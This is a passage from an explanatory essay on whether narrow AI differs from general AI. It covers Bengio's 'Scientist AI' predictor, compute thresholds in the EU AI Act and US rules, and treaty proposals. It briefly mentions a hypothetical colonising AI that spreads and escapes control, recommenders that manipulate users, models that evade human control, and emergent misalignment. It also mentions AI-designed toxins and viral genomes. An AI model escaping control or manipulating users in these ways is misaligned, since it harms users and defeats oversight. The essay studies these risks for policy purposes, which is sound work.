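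Stein measured use by downloads, which he could count for 3,854 of the servers. About 86% of the published tools were narrow-purpose, but they accounted for only 55% of downloads. Over the 16 months, general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and action tools rose from 27% to 65%. These two trends are closely related, since servers that could act made up 94% of general-purpose server downloads. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer.

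The rise in action tools is probably real, because the labels are fairly good and the change is large. The rise in general-purpose tools is less certain, because a single wrong label on a very popular server could shift the figures. Labelling errors that stayed constant over time would only make a real trend look smaller. Downloads also measure use imperfectly, since a developer may install a server and never use it, and the count leaves out private tools and those that companies build into their own chatbots.

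Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, so most of this activity still takes place outside hospitals and markets. The medical tools mostly did lower-stakes work, such as processing images, and did not authorise prescriptions. Payments are an exception, as the number of servers that could make them rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Drexler's services that develop other services also exist in a basic form. The share of new servers showing signs that an AI had helped write them rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. As far as anyone can tell from the records, people still decided what most of these tools were for. But an agent that can write the tools it lacks is not limited to those its developers supplied.

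### General without being an agent

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a more ambitious successor to Karnofsky's idea. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a second component that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could contain as much knowledge of medicine, markets and human behaviour as any agent, but would have no goals of its own. Unlike Waymo's car, which is narrow and acts on the world, this system would be general and only answer questions. If it works, generality and agency are separate properties, and an AI could become more general indefinitely without becoming disposed to spread.

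It is difficult to train an AI on human writing without it also learning human aims. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the form of the training data. If a web page claims that a certain diet cures diabetes, an ordinary language model learns to produce similar text. The proposed predictor would instead receive a record that the page made this claim on a certain date, and would estimate separately whether the claim is true. It would likewise treat a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off as evidence about the story's writer, not as an example to imitate.

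Training would also never reward a prediction for its effects. In the recommender example, such a system could predict that showing item B would change a user's tastes and lead to more clicks, but it would get no extra reward if someone then showed B. Bengio and colleagues therefore call it disinterested. The rule also forbids developers from training several versions and keeping whichever performs best after release. That selection would create the kind of outer loop that produced manipulation in the toy news feed.

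They prove a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of possible predictors with the same score on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R is at most one in a billion and C is at most 1,000, the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number, so the safety case depends on arguments that both are small.

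The argument for R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a dangerous plan would succeed only if the predictor wrongly called 40 steps safe, and that a randomly chosen predictor has a 50% chance of making each error, independently of the others. Only about one predictor in a trillion would make all 40 errors. But one network produces all the answers, so a single mistaken assumption could affect many of them, and the real share could be far larger. The argument for C is that nothing in training that ignores consequences should favour harmful predictors. This is plausible, though training could still favour them by accident.

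The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the predictor. The paper also specifies what converting the training data has to achieve, but doesn't give a finished method for doing it.

Anyone could turn a general predictor into an agent by asking it which command would be most likely to achieve some result, then having a short program run that command. This wouldn't work with a nodule detector, because it wouldn't return a plan whatever scan it was given. A narrow tool lacks the knowledge needed to choose useful actions as well as the ability to carry them out.

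#### The objection from economic pressure

Gwern's argument applies to Scientist AI as much as to Google Maps. People mostly want a trip booked, not advice on how to book one, so a company that sells agents should do better than one that sells a predictor. Bengio and colleagues reply that much of the benefit people hope for, especially in science, doesn't require agents. A system that predicts the results of possible experiments can help researchers choose the most informative one, which people can then carry out.

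They also accept that companies may build general agents anyway, and suggest using the predictor as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the system would block it if the estimate was too high. This partly answers Gwern's point about speed, because an automatic check could take a second instead of the five minutes a person takes.

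But the guardrail would have to be extremely accurate. If the predictor wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions, an agent that takes 1,000 actions to finish a job would stop ten times on average. At 0.01%, it would stop about once in ten jobs. Every stop delays the company's work, and the easiest way to reduce stops is to raise the level of risk at which the system blocks an action.

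## What does the distinction settle for risk and for regulation?

If narrow systems differ in kind from a colonising intelligence, improving a nodule detector will never make it break out of a hospital's computers. That removes one danger, but people can still misuse narrow systems or depend on them too much, and lawmakers still have to decide which systems to restrict and how to recognise them.

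### Catastrophe without a colonising AI

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, published *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*. Their software proposed new molecules and normally avoided those it predicted would be poisonous. For a conference on weapons control, they had it look for poisonous ones instead. In less than six hours it listed 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them. Some of the predictions may be wrong, and making any of the molecules would still take chemists, ingredients and a laboratory. But the software was about as narrow as a nodule detector, and it became dangerous without becoming more general.

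Biological design tools are AI models that propose proteins or DNA sequences with chosen properties. Jonas Sandbrink (2023) argued that a chatbot could help more people do the harm that experts can already do, while a design tool could let experts do worse harm than before. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported using Evo, a family of models trained on DNA, to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of about 300 designs worked. Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, and people had to build and test every design. But viruses spread by themselves, so a narrow model could help start a catastrophe that then continues without AI.

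Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a slower route in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If AI does most of the work and tax revenue comes from AI companies instead, the government has less reason to care what its citizens want. This can happen without any AI seeking power, and each decision to replace people can look sensible to whoever makes it.

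Oil-funded governments are a partial comparison. Some largely ignore their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. The main question is whether elections and courts keep working once a government no longer needs its people's labour. Kulveit and colleagues offer arguments about this but don't test them. Narrow systems could partly remove the need for labour, since thousands of them could each replace one kind of work. General models would probably do so faster, because employers wouldn't need a new system for every job.

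| Route to catastrophe | What keeps it going | Where people could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| A drug-design model proposes poisons | people who make and use them | laboratories and chemical suppliers |
| A biological design tool helps someone make a pathogen | people at first, then the pathogen | companies that make DNA to order, then public health services |
| AI replaces people throughout the economy | companies and governments that adopt it | laws and elections, while they still work |
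| A colonising intelligence spreads | the AI itself | its access to computers and money |

A difference in kind would rule out only the last of these for narrow systems. In the other three, the harm comes through people and institutions, or through a pathogen they have made. Switching off a design tool would not stop a pathogen already released.

### How the EU defines a general-purpose model

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other products. Companies can't easily check whether a model has significant generality, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can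 either generate language or turn text into images or video.

A common estimate of the number of operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and other parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A model with a billion parameters would reach 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission likes this measure because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, though it calls the measure an imperfect proxy for generality. It included language because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

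Neither test is final. A model that passes both is still not general-purpose if it does only a narrow set of tasks well, and one that fails can still be general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range. The guidelines illustrate this with imaginary models, each trained with 10^24 operations:

| What the model does | Does it pass both tests? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| generates text, after training on a broad range of it | yes | probably |
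| transcribes speech | yes | no, if it does nothing else well |
| writes music from prompts and lyrics | yes | no, if it does nothing else well |
| raises the resolution of images | yes, according to the Commission | no, if it does nothing else well |
| plays chess or video games | no | no, if it does nothing else well |
| models the weather | no | no, if it does nothing else well |

The image model is an odd case because it makes images from other images, and the test mentions only images made from text. The tests are useful for separating chess programs from chatbots, but for transcription and music models the answer depends on how many tasks the model does well. The tests were meant to spare companies from having to judge that.

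Providers of models classified as general-purpose must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. If a general-purpose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission enforces these duties with fines from 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

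Narrow systems can still fall under the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, which are due to cover AI in many medical devices, including nodule detectors.

#### Would a very large recommender count?

Meta's recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters is large enough to pass the rule's first test. By Meta's own comparison, a year of its training takes computing power on the scale of GPT-3's, which was about 3 × 10^23 operations. But the recommender fails the second test because it predicts what people will click or watch and doesn't generate language, images or video. The exception for unusually broad models wouldn't apply either, because it does nothing well except recommend. Training it a thousand times longer would make no difference, because the presumption of systemic risk applies only to general-purpose models.

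PLUM, the YouTube recommender that began as a Gemini language model, is harder to classify. It would resemble the transcription model if further training left it able only to name videos, but it would probably count as general-purpose if it could still write and reason about other subjects. Google couldn't avoid the rules by using such a model only in-house, because the Commission considers a model to be on the market if its in-house use is essential to a service for others.

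Evo 2, a biological design tool, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which comes to about 2 × 10^24 operations by the formula above. It writes genetic sequences, not language, so, like Meta's recommender, it would probably fall outside the definition. Excluding it is a reasonable judgement of how general it is, but a much less convincing one of how dangerous such models could become.

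### Rules based on reach and on scale

The EU regulates recommenders mainly through another law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, which doesn't depend on how general a system is. Online platforms, except the smallest companies, must explain the main factors that determine what they recommend. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, have heavier duties. Every year they must assess the risks that their services, including their recommenders, pose to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights, and act to reduce those risks. They must also undergo an independent audit and offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

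Under this law, a feed sorted by a simple formula could face the same duties as one sorted by a huge neural network if equally many people used it. This fits the evidence from field experiments, which found effects on people without showing that the ranker had any ambition. Approved researchers can also request data from the largest platforms, which might help them find out whether rankers change people to make them easier to predict.

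The EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act can apply to the same product. In January 2026, the Commission extended an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act to include the platform's switch to a recommender based on Grok, xAI's language model. The AI Act covers the provider of the general model, while the Digital Services Act covers how the platform's use of that model affects its users.

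California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, combines a test of breadth with a much higher threshold for computing power. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons and models that evade human control. A recommender trained only on clicks wouldn't qualify at any size, and neither would a general chatbot trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

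Another American rule took more account of what a model is trained on. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2's training compute would have been far below the first threshold but about 20 times the second. The biology threshold shows that a rule can single out a dangerous field without calling the models in it general.

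### Proposals that would restrict general AI

Some people want to go further and stop the development of the most powerful general systems while keeping useful narrow ones. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can do it safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports it. On the institute's page *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The campaign supports controllable tools for specific problems in fields such as health and energy. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that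 it is safe and controllable.

The statement would prohibit systems based on their breadth and skill, regardless of whether they act by themselves. It would allow a program that was better than everyone at breaking into computers and did nothing else, but prohibit a system that only answered questions if it were good enough at most of them. Nobody can be certain before training a model whether it will fall under the prohibition, so a government that adopted the statement would need some other measure to enforce it.

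In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would make developers of systems with all three strictly liable, so that they pay for any harm even if they were not careless. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability. He also wants lighter oversight for less powerful or more specialised systems, and hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI.

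Under this proposal, Waymo's car would fall outside the strictest category because it isn't general, and an ordinary chatbot would fall outside it because it isn't very autonomous. Claude Code has a good deal of all three properties, so its maker and a regulator might disagree about whether it has enough to qualify. Autonomy is the easiest of the three to change, because a customer can add scaffolding to a chatbot. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend grading autonomy separately, as the car industry does with its six levels of driving automation. They warn that applying one standard to very different agents would create needless barriers or dangerous gaps in oversight.

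#### A limit on computing power

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky criticised in 2012 under its former name. Their draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

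To enforce these limits, countries would track AI chips and allow groups of more than 16 leading chips, or their equivalent, only in monitored buildings. An H100, the chip used as the standard, performs roughly 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training. Sixteen of them would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24. A hospital could train an ordinary nodule detector without permission, but a secret project to build a leading general model would need many more chips.

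The treaty's limits on training don't follow the distinction between narrow and general AI. GPT-3 was broad enough to write essays and do sums, but it would fall within the monitored range, where a new model like it could get approval. Evo 2 works only with DNA, but it would be over the upper limit and need an exemption. Scher and colleagues accept that computing power is a rough guide to danger. They chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing power, so the treaty would also restrict some AI research.

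In his essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, instead proposed AI that is better than any person in a particular field but isn't an unlimited system with a high degree of autonomy. His main example is medical superintelligence. He is describing a company's plan, not drafting a law, so he doesn't say how an inspector would decide what counts as medical. A medical system might need to know about chemistry, statistics, insurance and how to persuade a frightened patient to take a drug.

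Evo 2 and an imaginary question-answering system show how differently the four proposals would work:

| Proposal | Evo 2 | An AI that outperforms everyone at most cognitive tasks but only answers questions |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | allowed | prohibited until the conditions are met |
| Aguirre | allowed, with oversight that depends on its risks | outside the strictest category while it can't act alone, but subject to limits on computing power |
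| Scher and colleagues | prohibited without an exemption | prohibited above 10^24 operations |
| Suleyman | allowed | broader than what he proposes to build |

### Are narrow systems easier to check?

One practical argument for treating narrow systems more leniently doesn't depend on whether they could become dangerous agents. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that narrow systems are easier to test because their tasks have limits. Their case study is policing, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

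Suppose a police force buys software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Its developers have to define a correct answer before they can train it. If the software makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 labelled pairs, its error rate is about 1%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 1.2%. The force can calculate this rate separately for men and women, or for different ethnic groups. It can also find out which parts of the photographs affect the answer. An officer remains responsible for deciding what to do with a match. Results from one force are useful to others because the task is the same.

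If the force asks a language model to summarise witness statements, it has no complete list of correct summaries to check them against. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead by leaving something out. Bias may show up in the choice between "aggressive" and "distressed", which an error rate doesn't measure. The model can explain its summary fluently, but the explanation may have little to do with how it produced the text. An officer who wants to check for omissions has to read the whole statement, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

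Relins and Birks acknowledge that some narrow systems have a poor record in criminal justice. They claim only that developers and auditors have workable ways to find the faults, not that narrow systems are safe. Narrow systems are also slow and expensive to build, which gives regulators time to examine them, whereas putting a general model to a new use takes only a prompt. Relins and Birks recommend preferring a narrow tool wherever one is feasible and pausing the use of general models in police operations until there is evidence about how they behave there.

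The argument is strong for summaries, but it rests partly on a confusion between narrow tasks and narrow models. A police force could use a general model only to sort reports into 12 categories of crime, with software that rejects any other output. It could then measure error rates on labelled reports just as it would for a narrow classifier. Radiology's Last Exam similarly tests general models and radiologists on the same cases. Relins and Birks would still treat the whole system as general-purpose, partly because a new version of the model may behave differently. The force could deal with much of this problem by keeping one version and retesting before it switches. Accuracy is measurable mostly because the task is limited, although a narrow model has that limit built in.

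#### Should medical AI be exempt from a slowdown?

After Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in September 2026, an opinion column on Townhall, a conservative American site, argued for leaving medical AI alone. The column objects that "AI" now covers both software that flags a lung nodule and models that might help with cyberattacks. It warns that alarm about the most advanced models could discourage patients and hospitals from using helpful tools. It cites an estimate that wider use of AI could save American healthcare $200–360 billion a year. It also says that a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients were harmed in a single month, and that reviewers judged 43% of the harm preventable.

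These figures show how much room there is for improvement but not how much AI would achieve. Not all of the column's examples support an exemption for narrow systems. AlphaGenome, which predicts how changes in DNA affect gene regulation, is a specialised model, but the column also praises OpenAI's use of a general-purpose model in antibiotic discovery. An exemption for medicine would cover both, so it would protect a field of use rather than a type of model. By the end, the column drops its own distinction and tells readers not to slow down AI at all.

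### Relabelling, adaptation and lost benefits

An exemption for narrow AI gives companies a reason to call their products narrow. In June 2025 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved about 85% of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. Doctors working without colleagues or reference books solved about 20%. The system fits Suleyman's idea of medical superintelligence, but its best version used OpenAI's general model, o3, with Microsoft software to organise the questions, tests and diagnosis.

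In such cases, Relins and Birks say the distinction "must follow the model, not the wrapper", so they treat a whole system as general-purpose if any step depends on a general-purpose model. This would stop a company from relabelling a chatbot as a medical tool. Applied strictly, though, it would also cover every system in which a general-purpose model played a small part, such as one that a clinic used only to tidy the wording of letters. Finding out which abilities a user can still reach through the wrapper would be more practical, but it would require testing, and users are good at finding ways round restrictions.

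Adaptation after release is harder to handle. The Commission treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Suppose the original training took 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The second company doesn't count as a provider because it is below the limit of 3 × 10^24, although it used 20 times the threshold for a general-purpose model. The rule spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, and the original provider keeps its duties. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a change matters. Fine-tuning on only a few thousand examples produced emergent misalignment, and adding scaffolding requires no training.

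A regulator could recheck systems whenever their tools, training or users change. That would have caught the change at the imaginary clinic where a nodule detector's marks began to trigger payments, but it would require far more inspections. Classifying a model once, based on its training, would cost less but couldn't cover everything people later do with it.

Restricting general models would also sacrifice some benefits, even if narrow models were exempt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up beneficial uses of AI, but think the risk of extinction justifies this. Narrow systems could replace some of these uses, but they need labelled data and specialists, and hospitals may lack both for rare diseases. Under the treaty, hospitals could keep using an existing general model such as Gemini 3 Pro, but nobody could train a better successor using more than 10^24 operations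 while the limit remained in force.
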